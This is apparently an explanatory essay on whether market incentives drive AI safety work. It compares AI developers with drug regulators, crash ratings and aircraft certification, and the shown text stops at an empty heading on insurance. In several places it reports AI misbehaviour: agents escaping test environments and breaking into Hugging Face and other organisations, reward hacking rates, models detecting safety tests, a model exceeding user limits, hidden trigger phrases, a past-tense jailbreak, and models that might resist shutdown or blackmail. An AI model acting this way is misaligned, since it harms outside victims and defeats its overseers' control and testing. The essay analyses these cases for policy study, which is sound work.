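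In the early 1970s the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many medicines reached British patients years before American ones, a gap that became known as the drug lag. He argued that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. In 1975 a British eye specialist reported that practolol could damage the eyes, which doctors had barely mentioned on Yellow Cards, and the maker soon withdrew it from general use. The delay had spared Americans that harm, but it may also have led to deaths, since similar drugs without the side effect do help people survive after a heart attack.

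Regulators have a reason to err towards delay. Parents of a child with phocomelia can identify the company and the official responsible, but the family of someone who died waiting for a drug usually doesn't know that the drug would have helped.

Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees that fund the FDA's reviewers, and in return the agency has promised to meet deadlines. Reviews became much faster. The essay in The New York Review of Books argued that this arrangement had made the FDA too lenient, citing Lotronex, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome. The FDA approved it in February 2000 despite knowing of side effects, and the maker withdrew it that November after five patients had died. Philipson and colleagues (2008), however, estimated that faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs approved under the new system had led to the loss of at most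 about 56,000. The 56,000 figure counts only drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, so it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale.

The FDA can now approve a drug with restrictions instead of refusing it. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that patients join a register, use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. Lotronex returned to the market in 2002, also with restrictions, after patients for whom nothing else had worked asked for it back.

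## Which AI safety work customers pay for

Drug makers advertised safety advantages that doctors could compare, such as fewer overdoses or ulcers, and AI developers can do the same with some of their safety work. A business that puts a chatbot on its website wants it to follow instructions, avoid false statements, refuse harmful requests and resist users who try to trick it. Research that improves these behaviors is marketable because the business will run into the failures itself and can change supplier.

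Other safety work deals with failures that customers have not experienced. Researchers ask whether a future model could help someone make a biological weapon, seek power against its developer's wishes, or behave well only while people are testing it. Customers cannot tell how thoroughly a developer has studied these questions, and most of the harm from such failures would fall on other people.

Some training methods can stop a chatbot both from insulting customers and from giving advice on weapons. But customers can check whether it is polite far more easily than whether it refuses dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, describes an experiment that got around a model's safeguards by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense, which few buyers would think to try.

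Customers may also prefer a less reliable product. In one study, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests, so a buyer comparing scores would have missed the difference.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

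A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which does not make it good at answering questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds these steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request.
2. People choose the answers they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model to predict these choices.
4. They adjust the first model so that it more often writes answers the second one rates highly.

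Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique. It also made models much more useful, because they began to respond to what a user meant instead of just continuing the text, and it made offensive answers less likely, which protects a company's reputation. A researcher worried about catastrophe and a manager worried about sales could therefore have funded the same work, so a company's spending on RLHF is weak evidence of its motive.

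The two motives stop supporting the same research when a model's answers become too difficult for people to judge. Researchers have proposed having two copies of a model criticize each other's arguments before a human judge, or giving a person many AI assistants to help check the answers. These ideas do little for today's customers. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favor ready-to-use techniques because they pay off sooner.

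### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues collected the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and assigned each to one research area. They then asked whether work in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful.

| Research area | Papers | Main commercial incentives |
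|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 (39%) | More helpful models, fewer embarrassing answers |
| Interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers) | 19 (24%) | Recruitment, possible rules on explaining decisions |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 (13%) | Use in higher-stakes work |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Regulation, evidence for safety claims |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 (4%) | Weak, and fixes could make products less useful |
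| Honesty | 3 (4%) | More reliable answers |
| New designs that are safe from the start | 2 (3%) | Weak, with distant benefits |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 (3%) | Privacy law, avoiding scandals |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 (1%) | Weak, with legal and reputational risks |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Useful cooperation between systems, but blame is hard to assign |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Weak, beyond allowing riskier models into use |

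Model organisms are fairly simple models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehavior. Publishing such work could alarm the public and encourage regulation. It could also help someone suing the company by showing that the company knew what might go wrong. Car makers had a similar reason to avoid writing down the risks of a design.

Preventing power-seeking can conflict with what customers want. An AI system that manages a supply chain has to make long-term plans and pursue its goals persistently, and those abilities are closely related to power-seeking.

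The ranking broadly fits the idea that companies fund profitable research, but published papers are a poor measure of funding. Honest AI would be very valuable to customers, yet the count includes only three papers on it. Companies have reasons to keep such work secret from competitors, and to keep research on resisting attacks secret from attackers. The count therefore probably understates the commercially useful work. It also doesn't measure how many people or how much computing power each project needed.

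Delaney and colleagues also overlooked some DeepMind research on how AI systems cooperate, and they put each paper in a single area even when it fitted several. They corrected an earlier version of the study because faulty code had excluded relevant papers.

### A larger count, and what it missed

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and more institutions. Of the 9,439 papers on generative AI it covered, published by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025, 1,178 were on safety and reliability. After an adjustment for shared authorship, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

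The companies concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them, mostly before release. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for problems that arise when people use AI, including medical and financial uses, misinformation, false answers, persuasion and copyright. These problems were mentioned in 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. The companies published about 9 papers on medical uses, and the universities published 53. No paper in the sample covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

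This result counts against the claim that demand steers safety work towards visible harms, since customers do encounter false answers and bad medical advice. Strauss and colleagues give two explanations. Companies have the best data on how their products fail, but publishing it could hurt sales and help people suing them. They also think the idea that AI might destroy humanity has drawn companies' attention away from everyday harms.

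The first explanation covers only what companies publish, so a company could still be spending heavily on fixing false answers in private. The 4% may also be too low. The search for accuracy problems used terms such as "hallucinations" and "factual error", so it would miss a paper that described the same problem as a lack of truthfulness. The dataset left out OpenAI's main paper on training models to follow instructions, which other papers had cited about 13,000 times.

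Neither count covers the period since March 2025, so they cannot show how the companies have divided their research since then.

### Why a supplier may stop too early

Even safety work that customers want can fall short if the developer receives only part of the benefit. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety data to collect. Each firm then negotiates its fee, decides whether to collect more data of its own, and competes for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is:

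cost = *a* + *b* / *n*^*β*

*n* is the amount of safety data behind the firm's version of the model, and *a* is the cost that would remain if the model were perfectly trained. The second term is the cost of avoidable errors, which shrinks as *n* grows and shrinks faster when *β* is larger.

Tsoy uses the example of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The numbers below are invented to show how the model works. Suppose that 20 agencies use the same model, and that:

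- the provider can collect a batch of safety data for $1,000, while an agency pays $5,000;
- the provider's data is less relevant to each agency, so *n* of its batches are worth only √*n* of the agency's own;
- *β* is 1, and errors cost each agency $50 million divided by its total number of useful batches;
- the provider and the agencies bargain equally well, so the provider gets half of whatever its data saves them.

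Each agency wants 100 useful batches, because a 101st would save it about $4,950 and cost $5,000. If the provider collects *n* batches, each of the 20 agencies can collect √*n* fewer, which saves them $100,000 × √*n* in total. The provider receives half of that saving and spends $1,000 per batch, so its profit is highest at 625 batches. The combined gain to the provider and agencies is highest at 2,500.

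| | Provider's choice | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Batches the provider collects | 625 | 2,500 |
| Their worth to each agency, in its own batches | 25 | 50 |
| Batches each agency adds | 75 | 50 |
| Useful batches per agency | 100 | 100 |
| Total spending on data | $8.1 million | $7.5 million |

The provider collects a quarter of the ideal amount because it pays the whole cost and keeps half of the benefit. The agencies would gain if they jointly paid the provider to collect more, but each negotiates its fee alone.

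In this example the shortfall wastes money without making the chatbots less safe, because the agencies make up the difference. If the provider has enough customers, it may collect so much data that the firms add none, and the amount it collects then determines how safe the product is. Competition complicates that case, because a firm with a safer chatbot takes business from its rivals and so values safety more than the industry as a whole does. The provider can share in that value through its fees, and may invest either more or less than would be best for the industry.

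In the model, making the provider share the firms' existing liability would change little, because the provider would charge higher fees. A minimum safety standard can raise investment, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The formula assumes that errors become less frequent in a predictable way as developers add data, and that the firms using the AI model bear the cost of those errors. A catastrophe that has never happened provides no such data, and most of its cost would fall on people other than the provider and its customers. Tsoy's measure of market welfare also leaves out direct harm to consumers, although an appendix considers it. A provider that invests the ideal amount for its industry could therefore invest too little for the public.

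### Harms outside the market

The passage on market failures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers some of what Tsoy leaves out. It describes the same weak incentives in AI that Polinsky and Shavell described for harms that are delayed, hard to trace or suffered by strangers. Its example is an AI system that lets someone create sexual images of a person without their consent.

The report adds that governments can face the same kind of race as companies. Those that see AI as strategically important may have to choose between faster development and stronger safety measures, especially if they think other countries are taking fewer precautions. Lawsuits may not correct the problem, because responsibility is divided among the model's developer, the application's developer, the deployer and the user.

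These arguments are plausible, but they rest mostly on theory. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market and inferred the problem from economics and research in other fields. Tsoy's paper adds a formal model but does not measure what any company spends.

An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, argued that a developer whose AI caused human extinction would never have to pay for the harm. The expert also pointed out that the victims of one AI company's recklessness would include the employees of all the others. Staff therefore have a personal reason to care about catastrophe, even though no company can protect its employees from the other companies.

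### Research without paying customers

Interpretability is the best evidence against a purely commercial explanation. It was the second-largest area in the 2024 count, yet Delaney and colleagues expected most customers to notice little of its progress in the near future. Safety evaluations, such as tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons or copy itself to another computer, are also evidence against it. Customers do not need a chatbot to pass these tests, and a bad result could damage the developer's reputation or delay a product.

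Both areas may still bring indirect returns. Understanding models better could help companies design more useful ones. Delaney and colleagues also thought that impressive interpretability work would attract technical staff, who can judge it better than customers can. Recruitment could make safety research profitable even if customers paid no more for the product, but only if researchers admire the work and companies publish it.

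Expected regulation better explains why companies work on safety evaluations. The EU's AI Act requires them for some general-purpose models, and several governments were considering rules requiring AI decisions to be explainable. A company that develops the tests can also influence what regulators ask for. Delaney and colleagues warned that it might choose tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. If regulation is the main motive, companies are likely to concentrate on whatever regulators measure, as car makers did with crash tests.

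Founders' motives probably matter too. All three companies in the study began with reducing large-scale AI risks as an important aim. Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 interpretability papers (the study elsewhere gives the total as 19), and Delaney and colleagues thought this might reflect the company's particular values and history. Its researchers also pioneered model organisms, despite the commercial reasons to avoid them. The three companies sold similar products in similar markets, so customer demand alone does not easily explain why Anthropic did so much more of this work.

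Strauss and colleagues also believe that ideas about existential risk shaped company research, although they regret it. Delaney and colleagues, however, left the values of leaders and staff out of their analysis of incentives because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice between research areas. They also thought that companies might become more driven by profit as the financial stakes grew.

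## AI developers' safety claims beside Volvo and crash ratings

Founders who worry about catastrophe can also use that worry to market their companies. Safety branding means presenting a company as safer than its rivals to win customers, staff or political trust. Anthropic is the clearest example among AI developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela left OpenAI in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety. Gioino reports that Anthropic's safety-first image has reassured corporate buyers.

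### What developers tell customers

Anthropic told businesses to expect "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines" in *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, a brochure from the period of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. In the brochure, GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, said Claude stood out for avoiding unsafe or deceptive behavior. The software company nCino had asked possible suppliers about trust and security early on, and found Anthropic ahead. Anthropic also credited Claude with helping the delivery company DoorDash halve the time it took to build a customer service system. All three examples concern visible risks, and Anthropic chose which customers to quote.

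Anthropic also used research on dangers its customers had not encountered. It described experiments in which models hid their intentions, gamed their performance measures, or behaved normally until a certain phrase set off hidden instructions. It presented each as a business risk, such as a data breach or a system that conceals poor results. This is some evidence that work on deliberately misbehaving models has more commercial value than might be expected. But Anthropic wrote that models can be "inadvertently trained" to respond to such a phrase, whereas in the experiment its researchers had planted the phrase on purpose.

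At an Amazon conference in June 2024, Amodei promoted Anthropic's models to business and government customers as safe, secure and less prone to invent facts. CIO Dive reported that he said safety did not conflict with having the best model, and that about 8% of the company worked directly on security. Google was also selling reliability, and announced new features to reduce invented facts the same week.

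Developers also publicise work against misuse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, credits OpenAI with regular reports on malicious users it has stopped, and Google DeepMind with strong watermarks. Its reviewers found that public reassurances from leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

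### The race to the top

Amodei calls his broader argument a "race to the top". In his account, a company that cares about safety competes at the frontier and adopts good practices, such as interpretability research or a written safety policy. If those practices help it win staff and customers, its rivals copy them and the industry becomes safer.

A simple example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that two careless developers each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and that a careful one would add 0.5. Without the careful developer, the total is 4 points. If it competes and makes its rivals safer by a fraction *r*, the total is:

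0.5 + 4 × (1 − *r*)

This is below 4 only if *r* is more than 0.125, so the careful company has to make its rivals an eighth safer to offset the risk it adds. If competing with it makes them hurry instead, *r* is negative and everyone would be better off without the company.

The evidence on *r* is mixed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do as its models become more dangerous. This may partly reflect imitation, but the Future of Life Institute points out that the latest versions came as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Its reviewers also found that four of the five companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause, so rivals may copy weaker commitments as well as good practices.

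### The AI Safety Index

The Index is the closest equivalent to a star rating for AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, wants to make companies' safety practices comparable and so create pressure on their reputations. The latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and works as follows:

1. Staff collect public documents, research papers, news reports and test results, and send each company a survey.
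2. They sort the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas.
3. Seven volunteer experts grade each company in each area from A to F, giving the indicators whatever weight they think right.
4. The institute averages the grades and keeps each expert's own grades confidential.

The Future of Life Institute gave these overall grades, with four of the six areas shown:

| Company | Overall grade and score | Previous grade (winter 2025) | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
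|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D− | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | C− | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | C− | D− | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | D− | F | F | D− |
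| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not rated | F | F | F | D− |

No company did better on existential safety, its preparation for systems that could threaten humanity, than on current harms. This fits the claim that firms attend to visible risks first, but existential safety is a harder subject, and the panel may have judged it more strictly. The reviewers called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate" and objected that many of these efforts aim to detect dangerous models, which does not prevent the danger.

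Small differences in the grades mean little. OpenAI fell 0.02 short of the 2.3 it needed for a C+. If all seven experts graded it, it would have earned the C+ had one of them marked it a single step higher in every area. A small difference can also change a crash rating near a threshold, but engineers measure a car's door pillar in centimetres, while these scores are averages of opinions.

The Index also rewards companies for disclosing information, through ten of its 37 indicators. Four companies did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and they took the bottom four places. They may have had the least to report, or the panel may have marked them down for lack of evidence. Mistral objected that the method does not suit its practice of publishing models that anyone can download and modify.

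Researchers could check whether drivers of well-rated cars died less often, but the biggest gap in the AI grades is that nobody has shown that a company with a C+ causes less harm than one with a D. Such a study may be impossible for the risks the institute cares about most, because it would cover nine companies with very different products and there has been no catastrophe to count.

### Tests of the models themselves

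When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes their safety tests and the results. A system card can reveal weaknesses that a buyer would never find. But the developer chooses the tests and decides what to report, and two companies may measure the same danger differently, as European car makers did before Euro NCAP.

Government testers measure what a model could do if misused. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking ability. Crash testers never had the power to delay a release, but a capability test does not show how often people will misuse a model or whether its safeguards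 will hold.

Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, now runs a comparison much closer to a crash test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched late in 2026, which covers 17 tests of models working as agents, meaning that they take actions as well as answer questions. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task:

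| Model | Developer | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Google did worst in this table, but two of its other models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they were reading. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time against these two models, compared with 94.3% against an Nvidia model. A buyer therefore learns more from each model's score than from the company's reputation.

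The reward hacking test used 25 scenarios. A rate of 0.8% is one failure in 125, so Gray Swan presumably ran each scenario several times. By the rule of three, even 125 independent runs without a failure would only rule out rates above about 1 in 42, and repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. The test is large enough to distinguish 0.8% from 62.8%, but it gives almost no information about one-in-a-million failures.

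Car makers could strengthen only the side of the car that testers hit, and an AI model may likewise behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI has reported that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page. If so, a better score could mean that a model is safer or that it is better at recognising tests.

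### How the claims compare

Five features helped to make Volvo's research and crash ratings credible, although Volvo lacked two of them:

| | Volvo | Crash ratings | AI developers' own claims | AI Safety Index | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published data on real harm | Yes, from tens of thousands of crashes | Yes, from records of fatal crashes | Some incidents, but no harm rate per use | None of its own | None, only staged tests |
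| Methods shared with rivals | Belt patent and papers, but not case files | Yes | Some research and safety frameworks | Yes | Some new tests due for release |
| Same test for every company | No | Yes | No | Yes, 37 indicators | Yes |
| Independent tester | No | Yes | Mostly no, with some outside testing | Yes | Yes, though it develops some tests with Nvidia |
| Results checked against real harm | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

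Volvo earned much of its credibility by counting injuries on real roads, not through staged demonstrations such as its 1990 monster truck advertisement. An AI developer could similarly publish how many times its models cause specified harms per million uses. Large developers have enough users to measure common failures this way.

Outsiders would also need the AI equivalent of police crash records. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a new US government body, assigned an official to set up incident reporting. Good records would help validate tests for frequent harms, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

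### Promises to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs, using levels based on the biosafety levels of laboratories. In the business brochure, Anthropic called the policy's criteria "clear, actionable" and said the policy led the industry. The company had also promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic expressed its concern about rivals more clearly in a later warning to investors. It said that other developers may not adopt similar measures and that its own approach may not remove the remaining risk, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

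The reasoning is coherent, because a company that stops alone loses customers and influence while the danger from its rivals remains. But a promise that applies only when a company is comfortably ahead gives the least protection when competition is fiercest. It also depends on the company's own estimate of its lead, which customers cannot check. By contrast, any driver could check whether Volvo had kept its promise to limit its cars to 180 km/h.

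The Index panel accused the industry of "moving goalposts" and recommended that Anthropic restore its commitment. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than Anthropic's policy change, which removed a guarantee but did not commit the company to releasing anything.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare these policies with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, because the companies write the rules, test themselves and enforce the results. They warn that each release without a disaster makes the next release easier to approve. They studied three famous disasters, so they can show how organisations drift towards failure but not how often it happens. The comparison may be too favourable to AI developers,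 since Boeing at least had to satisfy an outside authority.

OpenAI paused some work in 2026 after its agents broke into another company's systems. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks. In September it also paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within the limits users set.

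These decisions show that a leading developer can stop some of its work without waiting for its rivals. They are weaker evidence that it would accept a long delay, since OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, according to Zvi's weekly AI newsletter (*AI #195*). OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers would notice an agent that exceeds its instructions.

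### What customers did after the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The two companies held the top two places in the Index, which used evidence up to 3 June. These incidents do not prove that the ranking was wrong, because both companies also had some of the most capable agents and may have disclosed more than others.

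If customers punished these failures, the effect should have started to appear in sales between July and September. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue for that quarter was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the previous quarter. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. Together these figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so quarterly growth slowed from nearly 150% to 45%.

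The slowdown is weak evidence of a penalty. OpenAI's incident involved far more agents, yet Zvi thinks Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, compared with over $40 billion reported in mid-August. A rise that large in under seven weeks may partly reflect different ways of measuring revenue.

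Other explanations for Anthropic's slowdown are at least as plausible:

- Customers disliked some of its models, while OpenAI's new one impressed them.
- Some buyers may have objected to how Anthropic stored data from its Fable model.
- Demand may fall in the summer.
- Two clients provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. At the third quarter's level that is about $3.4 billion, so one client's decision could change the growth rate considerably.

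Customers also had little reason to leave one company for the other, since both had been involved in break-ins. The break-ins happened during the developers' own tests and the victims were outsiders, so a business using a chatbot might reasonably have thought it was unaffected.

The airline studies suggest a better method. Researchers would need to track individual customers' use of each model before and after the disclosures, adjust for prices and new releases, and compare the results with use of models from a developer that had no publicised break-in. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 will also let researchers measure how its share price responds to future incidents.

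### Whether to advertise safety at all

In August 2026 Gioino argued in Fortune that Amodei should learn from airlines, which stopped advertising safety because it reminded passengers of crashes. She thinks his warnings persuade engineers, business buyers and investors, who take them as a sign of diligence, but frighten everyone else. Her main example is an Anthropic television advertisement that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said he had thought was satire. It showed a burning house, facial recognition and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI.

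The polls she cites show that the public is suspicious of AI. In a Gallup survey, nearly half of adults under 30 said that AI does more harm than good, up sharply in a year. More than three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they trust AI only rarely or sometimes. But the polls do not show that safety advertising caused this distrust, which may be a reaction to job losses, false answers or the companies themselves.

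According to Gioino, Amodei wrote on X that warnings from him and other AI executives had not caused the negative mood. He blamed the industry's failure so far to deliver enough of the benefits it had promised, such as cures for diseases. He has an interest in that answer and has not tested it either. A survey could compare people who had seen Anthropic's warnings with similar people who had not.

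Volvo is a difficult case for Gioino's argument because it advertised safety for decades without putting people off cars, whereas nervous air passengers could take the train. AI use has kept growing despite low trust, so for now AI resembles driving more than flying in this respect. Airlines also had a regulator and shared safety data, and an AI developer would not create either by no longer talking about danger.

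Developers could instead discuss risks in detail with businesses and keep them out of public advertising, as Boeing did when it promoted the 707's fail-safe structure in a confidential film. This would be difficult for Anthropic. The New Republic reports that the company told investors that people who use Claude on their own often later promote it at work, so public distrust could eventually reduce its business sales.

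A company that sells shares in the United States also has to disclose its main risks. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1*, the document required before a stock market listing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

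Anthropic told businesses that its rigorous safety measures significantly reduced the risk of unintended behavior, but it later told investors in a filing that it could not guarantee its safeguards would be adequate. Both statements can be true, but the second is probably the better guide to what the company knows, because investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing.

Critics still found the risk disclosure in Anthropic's IPO filing incomplete. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. Zvi thinks that, to look like a normal company, Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing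 also lists Amodei's reputation as a business risk.

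## Approval, liability and insurance for rare AI catastrophes

Anthropic told investors that its safeguards might prove inadequate, but most of the people who would suffer in an AI catastrophe are neither its investors nor its customers. Some researchers therefore want an outsider to control the risk, such as a regulator whose approval each model would need or an insurer that would have to pay for the harm.

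### Approving models as the FAA approves aircraft

*Certified Safe* (2024) is a detailed plan for prior approval of AI models. It borrows from drug regulation, but mainly from the FAA's type certification of aircraft. It covers any model that a developer intends to train with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that make up training. A new federal agency would oversee five phases:

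| Phase | What the developer does | What the agency controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Discusses its plans informally | Receives a report of the planned computing power |
| Before training | Describes the model, its safeguards and its security against theft, and predicts its abilities at each stage of training | Authorises training |
| Training | Tests the model at each stage and plans the final safety tests | Sets the safety requirements and can pause training |
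| Compliance | Runs the safety tests | Checks the results and permits release, with conditions |
| After release | Keeps up the required safeguards | Can order a recall |

The predictions are the plan's most useful feature because they would let the agency check many times, before anyone was harmed, whether a developer understood its own model. If a model turned out more capable than predicted, the agency could demand better safeguards or stop the training. A developer that predicted too much capability would have to spend money on safeguards it did not need. De Havilland would have failed a check like this, since the Comet cabin in the water tank lasted less than a third as long as the company had expected.

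The safety requirements are the weak point. FAA rules are specific enough to test. For example, an airliner's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. When a design has unusual features, the FAA adds special conditions, and the Airbus A380 needed 32 of them. *Certified Safe* does not attempt a full list of requirements for AI. Two of its examples are a low rate of biased answers on a standard test and obedience to websites' instructions for automated visitors. Testers can count both kinds of failure, but testing whether a model could ever help start a pandemic is much harder. *Certified Safe* warns that very specific requirements can create an "illusion of safety assurance". Approval might therefore be strictest about the risks customers already notice.

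*Certified Safe* cites the record of American commercial aviation to support its choice of regulatory model, which it says had only two deaths from 2010 until the plan was written. That figure excludes the 346 people who died on foreign airlines in the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had approved using incomplete information from Boeing. The plan recognises a similar danger with AI, where a developer could report false results or secretly use an unapproved model inside the company.

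The computing threshold would also become outdated. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. As training methods improve, models below a fixed threshold will become as dangerous as those it originally covered.

### Why drug trials are a poor model

In a drug trial, researchers give a fixed product to many patients and count the harms. AI developers can measure common failures well because they can run a model millions of times, far more than the number of patients a drug company can recruit. But nobody can stage a real catastrophe to see whether a model would cause it.

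Experience after release would not settle the question either. To show that releasing a new generation of model carries less than a 1% chance of catastrophe, regulators would need about 300 generations without one, by the rule of three. If nine companies each released a new generation every year, this would take 33 years. If the risk were 1%, regulators would expect three catastrophes over that period.

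Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell describe other differences in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). When many companies build on the same model, it is hard to define the product. Both the kinds of harm and their frequency are uncertain, and the harm can spread to people who never used the product. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that regulators need better tests and experience with other rules before approval could work well.

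Drug approval also comes too late for some AI risks, because it mainly controls sale. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own tests, before any sale. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring permission before training, which deals with this better than copying drug law would. Drug regulators do control trials, so the closer parallel would be a permit to test a model at all.

### What aviation shows about competition

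Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) examines whether competition was pushing aviation firms to adopt AI recklessly. Gupta's *Research summary* (2020) reports that Hunt used interviews and a study of how the industry was adopting automation, and found little evidence that competition would overwhelm safety. Firms were using AI to plan routes and predict which parts needed maintenance, but not to take full control of flights. Certification was slow, and there was no agreed way to show that such systems were safe. The industry also discouraged firms from competing on safety. After many airlines objected, Airbus withdrew an advertisement implying that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's.

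Hunt's finding is encouraging, but the firms involved already needed a regulator's permission to put AI in charge of an aircraft. The finding is therefore better evidence for prior approval than for leaving AI developers to restrain themselves. Competition can distort safety decisions even when approval is required. Boeing, for example, kept pilot training for the 737 MAX short to compete with Airbus.

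Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, credit regulation with most of aviation's progress in safety. They report that the chance of a fatal crash per departure was 1 in 25,000 in the United States or Canada in 1959, and about 1 in 29 million in the United States or the EU in recent years. Regulation surely helped, but so did better engines, which airlines had commercial reasons to want. The improvement also took about sixty years and depended on investigating many crashes, so an industry can learn this way only if it survives its accidents.

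Without that experience, developers would need very strong evidence from analysis and tests. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in safety-critical software, argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday systems do, and that the methods used for everyday systems do not scale up to provide it.

### Making an insurer pay

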